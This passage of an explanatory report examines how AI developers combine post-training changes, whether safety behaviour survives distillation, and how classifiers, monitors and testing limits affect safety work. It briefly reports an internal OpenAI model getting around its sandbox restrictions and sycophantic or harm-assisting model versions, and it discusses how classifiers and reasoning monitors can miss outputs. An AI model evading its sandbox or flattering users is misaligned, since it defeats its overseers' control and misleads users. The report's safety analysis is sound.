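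Several other developers now work this way. DeepSeek trains separate experts for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then distills them into one model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports distilling five experts because merging weights or training on one domain after another often caused a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse.

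Zhipu, another Chinese developer, kept its RL stages in sequence, which *GLM-5* (2026) warns can gradually erode earlier skills. To recover those skills, Zhipu added a final round of distillation with checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers. Gnani.AI later used an old checkpoint to repair its model in a similar way. Distillation can itself cause forgetting if the teachers take turns, as the drop in logic scores during a code stage showed. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* found that also training the student to match its previous version raised the average score.

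However, the teams cannot work entirely independently. NVIDIA used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and many of the teams had trained their teachers on their own SFT data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that these teachers did not combine well at first. On a test of office work, the student scored 28.9 before distillation and 35.3 afterwards, far below the teacher's 49.5. When NVIDIA gave the student a little SFT on data like the teachers' before distillation, it scored 46.7 afterwards.

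Ma and colleagues saw a similar problem when they replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model. The student's score on one competition fell from 51.5% to 45.6%, and to below 1% with another version of the training loss. A safety specialist built from last year's model may therefore be a poor teacher for this year's, even if it behaves well itself.

### Does safety survive the joining?

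The benchmarks in these comparisons mostly measure ability. Several large models had a specialist for safety or honesty, but the published results give little evidence of how much of the specialist's behaviour the final model kept.

| Model | Relevant specialist | Related result for the joined model |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Safety alignment | None among the distillation results |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Resisting hidden instructions; admitting uncertainty | Score for avoiding false answers rose from 46.3 to 78.7 (teacher: 87.0) |
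| Solar Open 2 | Safety; declining to answer when unsure | Preferred to a rival model on safety in Korean conversations |
| Beam | Helpfulness, safety and conversation | Refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests |

Nemotron 3 Ultra provides the best evidence, because NVIDIA published scores for the student, the teacher and the joined model. The joined model kept about 80% of the teacher's advantage over the student in avoiding false answers. The other safety-related teacher learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents such as support tickets and résumés. None of the 11 tests in NVIDIA's main table of distillation results measures that skill.

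The evidence for the other two models is harder to interpret. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Upstage, a South Korean company, distilled 12 specialists into a 250-billion-weight model. The report's safety result comes from a blind comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash over 835 conversation turns. The final model did well, but the comparison does not show whether it matched its own safety specialist. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection trained and evaluated Beam's alignment expert separately from its agentic expert. A good refusal rate in the finished model is encouraging, but measuring any loss from distillation would require the expert's refusal rate on the same prompts.

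Smaller experiments test safety more directly. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) examines whether resistance to attacks can be transferred from a teacher model that learned safe behaviour during pretraining to an ordinary student model. Both models had 1.7 billion weights. On-policy distillation transferred much of the resistance and largely preserved the student's usefulness. Training the student on the teacher's responses sometimes left it easier to attack than ordinary safety training did.

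*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) proposes using two teachers to repair a model whose refusals have weakened during fine-tuning. The original model supervises responses to harmful prompts, and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model supervises responses on the new task. This is convenient for developers because they already have both teachers.

Distilling safety can also have side effects. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) examines teacher models that receive written safety principles in their prompt. These teachers tend to give short, cautious answers that resemble one another, and the student learns this style along with the safe behaviour. The paper's remedy is to retrain the teacher before using it to train a student.

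The methods tested most directly for safety have been tried mainly on small models, while the evidence for methods used at commercial scale is mostly that they preserve ability. A company that already trains specialist models could fill much of this gap with little extra work by running its safety evaluations on the starting model, the safety specialist and the joined model.

### Safeguards outside the weights

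A developer can also make a safety change without training the main model. An input classifier, usually a smaller model, screens each request and blocks those it classifies as harmful. An output classifier does the same with responses. The developer can use a system prompt to specify how the model should handle a new kind of request. Since none of these changes the weights, a developer can add or withdraw them between model generations, and they cannot reduce the model's underlying ability in unrelated areas such as mathematics or Hindi.

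The main drawback of classifiers is false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A developer could raise the threshold for blocking, but the classifier would then miss more harmful requests. Another option is to use the classifier only to select requests for a slower, more accurate check.

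False alarms also accumulate. If five classifiers each block a different 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block 2.5%. The benefits may not add up in the same way. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but still 10% if the same disguised requests got past both.

External safeguards can also interact with the model. A system prompt that demands shorter answers gives an output classifier less text to judge, and Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code shows that such an instruction can also affect the model's work. A new model generation may phrase harmful answers in ways that a classifier trained on the old generation does not recognise. Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend even more on how the model is trained, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra.

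One safeguard can also hide the failure of another. If an input classifier blocks nearly every dangerous request, a developer who tests only the complete system may not notice that the model's own refusals have weakened until someone gets past the classifier. Testing the model with each safeguard on and off would reveal this. It is much easier than testing combinations of training changes, because the developer doesn't have to train another model for each combination of safeguards.

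Some safety changes do not work outside the model's weights. A classifier can block instructions for making a weapon, but if it blocks a flattering answer, the system still has to give the user a better one. A classifier also cannot protect a model that people download and run themselves, because they can run the model without it.

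## How many safety changes fit into one model generation

If changes to a model affect one another, a developer may be able to make only a few safety changes in each model generation. This bottleneck argument has five premises:

1. A change to shared weights has effects beyond its target.
2. Separate tests of several changes do not predict what the changes will do together.
3. Testing changes together takes training runs and time.
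4. The release date limits both.
5. Safety changes compete with other changes for them.

There is good evidence that post-training changes have side effects, although many were small. But most of the documented incidents began with product changes, such as a reward for pleasing users or a limit on the length of answers, so they show that product changes can harm safety. The claim that only a limited number of safety changes fit into one model generation needs separate evidence that safety changes also interfere with one another or with the product changes made alongside them.

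### Do safety changes conflict with one another?

The most direct evidence comes from *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which applied pairs of protective changes to six small assistants with 1 to 8 billion weights. It used two methods for reducing harmful answers, two for making a model forget private information and two for reducing stereotypes. Each pair combined methods with different aims and was tested in both orders, giving 144 ordered pairs across the six models.

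They counted a conflict when the later change achieved its own aim but increased the risk that the earlier change had reduced. This happened in 57 of the 144 cases. They measured its size as the share of the earlier gain that the later change reversed:

(risk after both − risk after the first) / (risk at the start − risk after the first).

For example, if one change lowers the rate of harmful answers from 60% to 40% and the next raises it to 45%, the second change has undone a quarter of the improvement.

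In 26 of the 57 conflicts, the later change reversed less than a tenth of the earlier gain. Losses that small could be noise because the researchers trained each pair only once. In the other 31, the loss was at least a tenth. The later change strengthened the earlier protection by at least a tenth in 55 cases, so safety changes helped one another more often than they did noticeable harm.

Only ten cases reversed more than half of the earlier gain. In seven, the same adversarial training method followed a method for reducing stereotypes. The other three involved one small Gemma model that had first been trained with DPO to avoid harmful answers. A developer who finds a similar cluster might avoid most of the large reversals by replacing a single method.

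The results would still have been hard to predict. Applied after DPO, one method for making a model forget private information reversed 70% of the safety gain in the smaller Gemma model. In the larger one, the same sequence cut harmful answers further, from 26.7% to 14.4%.

These figures measure side effects of the later change, which might have raised the risk just as much without the earlier one. The setup also made conflict more likely, because nothing in the later training protected the earlier gain. Meng and colleagues reduced the losses in the six conflicts they selected by adding a penalty for undoing the earlier change's effect on the model's internal activity.

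*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of methods for correcting facts, compressing a model and removing hazardous knowledge. The order of the methods often mattered a great deal. A general knowledge score was a poor guide to whether two methods worked well together, which supports the premise that ordinary tests do not predict how changes combine.

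### How many models a developer would have to train

Ten changes form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, but a developer could study every pair by training a balanced selection of the combinations, called a fractional design. If interactions among three or more changes are negligible, a standard design of this kind needs 128 models. Grömping's *Creating clear designs* gives this figure for 9 to 11 changes. A table of standard designs from the statistics software company Minitab gives the same figure, and shows that 64 models would not be enough to separate the effects of some pairs.

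Less regular designs need fewer models. Anderson and Whitcomb, in *Screening Process Factors in the Presence of Interactions*, describe computer-generated designs that use the minimum number of models or one more. For ten changes the minimum is 56, because the designs must estimate the starting level, ten separate effects and 45 interactions between pairs of changes.

Even 56 full post-training runs would be a lot for a large model. Shorter runs would take less compute, but in the joint-reward experiment by Lu and Jiang they would not have revealed most of the damage. However, a developer needs only one combination that works, and it can test that combination directly without understanding every pair. The important questions are then how often the combined model fails and how hard it is to repair.

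Suppose each change has a 2% chance of causing a regression serious enough to block the release, and each pair has a further 1% chance of causing one together. If these events are independent, the probability that n changes combine cleanly is

0.98ⁿ × 0.99^(n(n−1)/2).

The table shows this probability, along with the results for a lower rate and for no interactions at all. All the rates are invented.

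| Changes | Pairs | Clean if 1% of pairs fail | Clean if 0.1% of pairs fail | Clean if no pairs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| 10 | 45 | 52% | 78% | 82% |
| 20 | 190 | 10% | 55% | 67% |

With 20 changes, the answer depends mostly on how often pairs of changes fail, and no developer has published that rate for a commercial model. The rate cannot be taken from Meng and colleagues' results, because they tested small models and few of the conflicts they found would necessarily block a release. The serious conflicts they found also clustered, whereas the formula assumes faults are independent.

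If a combination fails, the developer could still add the changes one at a time and discard any that cause a regression. At these rates, reaching 20 working changes would take 22 or 23 attempts on average, so the developer would discard only two or three. The next change would succeed with probability 0.98 × 0.99²⁰, or about 80%. This chance falls gradually as changes accumulate, with no sharp cutoff.

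Because changes can interact, each attempt has to wait for the result of the one before. If a training run and its tests took a week, 20 changes would take about four and a half months. The time available for a model generation would therefore limit how many changes the developer could make.

### Finding the changes at fault

Adding changes in batches is faster as long as most batches work. If a batch of ten changes causes a regression and a single change is responsible, the developer can find it by halving the batch. The developer retrains the model with five of the changes. If the regression reappears, the cause is among those five, and otherwise it is among the other five. Repeating this finds the cause in at most four training runs, or five for a batch of 20.

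Halving the set of changes to find the cause of a regression can fail when two changes cause it only in combination. If the developer splits ten changes into two random groups of five, there is a 56% chance (25 of the 45 pairs) that the two end up in different groups, in which case each group passes even though the full set fails.

The developer can still find the responsible changes by keeping one group in place while repeatedly halving the other, then doing the reverse, which takes up to six more runs. The developer can also train ten models at once, leaving a different change out of each. If two changes cause the regression only in combination, it disappears in the two models that lack one of them, and the developer can drop either change. But this method fails if two changes each cause the regression by themselves, because every model still contains at least one of them.

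All these searches depend on the developer correctly judging whether a model has the regression. If each comparison is wrong 10% of the time, a search that needs four correct comparisons in a row succeeds only 66% of the time.

### How small a regression tests can detect

A common rule of thumb for comparing two versions of a model is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²,

where p is the original pass rate, δ is the fall to detect and n is the number of prompts for each version. With this many prompts, the test detects a real fall about 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,600 prompts per version. Detecting a fall to 89% takes about 14,400.

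By the same rule, a test with 596 prompts, the size of OpenAI's test of compliance with its Model Spec, can reliably detect only falls of about 5 points or more. Giving both versions the same prompts helps, because some prompts are hard for both. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of prompts needed, according to the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). The paper recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new evaluation, which would be enough to detect a 3-point fall under these assumptions but not a 1-point fall.

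Testing on more prompts cannot remove the differences between training runs. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the training data and the starting values of the added weights. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark. This spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe they studied. They calculated that detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs of each version.

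Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, and here one low score accounts for nearly all of that noise. The noise also depends on the behaviour being measured. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, so a developer would need far fewer runs to detect a large change in the language of reasoning.

Safety scores vary between runs too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared groups of five models that differed only in their random seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-weight Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Even without retraining, random sampling and changes to the sampling settings altered models' safety decisions on about a quarter of prompts, according to a finding by Larsen cited in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026).

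Noise between training runs is less of a problem for approving a model than for diagnosing a regression. A developer can directly test the weights it plans to release. But to learn which change caused a regression, it has to separate the effect of each change from the noise.

Variation between runs is an argument for the larger designs. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found, an interaction estimated from four single models has a standard error of 8.8 points, which makes the estimate too imprecise for most purposes. In the 128-model design, every model contributes to every estimate, and the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. With 56 models it would be at least 2.4 points. A developer that cannot train that many models may release a good one without learning which changes made it good.

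### Delays, omissions and repairs

Release schedules can delay a fix. GPT-5.5 did not include the goblin fix because its training had already begun. But other accounts from developers suggest that schedules leave some room for late safety work.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4 would help plan terrorist attacks if told to. Fortune reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had accidentally left a dataset out of the training, and that restoring it largely solved the problem. This safety change was therefore missing because of an oversight, not a conflict with another change. Anthropic credits several rounds of further training with largely resolving this and other problems. The finished model still took more initiative than its predecessors, sometimes too boldly.

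According to Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the results of early alignment evaluations mainly affected how much harmlessness training the company used and how strongly that training emphasised sensitivity to system prompts. The company also tried a few dozen RL prompts aimed at particular behaviours, but these had no appreciable effect. A simple count of safety changes is therefore less informative, because doubling the amount of harmlessness training is one change but could have more side effects than ten small additions.

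OpenAI has paused the use of a model to rework its safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited use by employees, it took unwanted actions that the company's evaluations had not captured, such as getting around the restrictions of its sandbox. OpenAI describes its response in this order:

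1. It paused internal access to the model.
2. It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen.
3. It trained the model further, for example to remember instructions better during long sessions.
4. It added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions, and can pause the session and alert the user.
5. It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.
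6. It replayed some of the earlier cases with the new safeguards in place.
7. It restored limited access and continued to adjust the safeguards, which at first interrupted users too often.

The company does not give dates for the individual steps. This case also does not show what the company would do close to a public launch, since the pause affected only internal use.

Several of these steps did not change the model's weights. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* lists further measures that also left the weights unchanged, including stronger isolation of the computers that run model-written code and wider monitoring of reasoning during training. Such measures do not compete for training runs in the same way as changes to the weights.

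### More releases, or more from each change

If each release has room for only a few safety changes, a developer can make more of them by releasing more often. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year. At that pace, five safety changes in each update would make 25, far more than the developer could comfortably test in a single batch.

But even with frequent releases, new changes can interact with earlier ones that stay in the training recipe. At the invented rates above, the first batch of five changes has an 82% chance of working. The fifth batch joins 20 existing changes and creates 110 new pairs, so its chance of causing no new regression is 30%. Frequent releases do make the cause of a new regression easier to find, because it must involve at least one of the five latest changes.

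Developers already combine many adjustments in one model, often with good results. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model generally did as well as or better than Opus 4.7 on harmful requests, mental health, child safety, and bias and integrity, though it tended to give over-elaborate refusals. Such results make it unlikely that safety changes usually ruin one another. However, a system card covers only the model the company chose to release, so it doesn't show how many changes the company tried or which ones it had to leave out.

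A developer may also need fewer changes than the argument implies, because a single broad change, such as the RL on beneficial traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues tested, could replace several narrow ones. Training specialist models in parallel would give a safety team more attempts before the release date.

### Other limits on safety work

A developer could run out of staff, computing power or willingness before it reaches the limit on how many changes a model can take. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model echoes its user, but that neither was yet part of its launch approval process. By November, its pre-launch review included an evaluation for emotional reliance. OpenAI gave no reason for the delay, but coupling cannot explain it, because an evaluation does not change the model's weights. A staff shortage or low priority is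 a more plausible explanation.

OpenAI could have held back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without solving any technical problem, so launching it was a matter of willingness. More computing power would not have changed that decision, although it might have helped OpenAI find the cause of the sycophancy afterwards.

The claim that safety changes compete with product changes for training runs has the least public evidence. It is plausible, since both need the same processors and the same final run, but developers do not publish how they divide their experiments between the two. A company that trains specialist models in parallel may also have less competition than one that trains everything in sequence. Safety and product changes could also compete because they conflict. If a safety change and a coding change work separately but not together, the company has to drop one, and its choice depends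 on its priorities as much as on its computing budget.

No developer appears to have published how many safety changes its teams proposed for a model and how many it shipped. A useful record would also include the reason the company dropped or delayed each of the others: it failed by itself, it failed only when combined with other changes, there was no time to test it, nobody was available to work on it, or the company judged its drawbacks for users too great. The bottleneck argument would be stronger if most of these changes had failed only in combination or could not be tested in time. Better ways of combining changes would do little to increase the number that reach users if most had failed by themselves or lacked staff.
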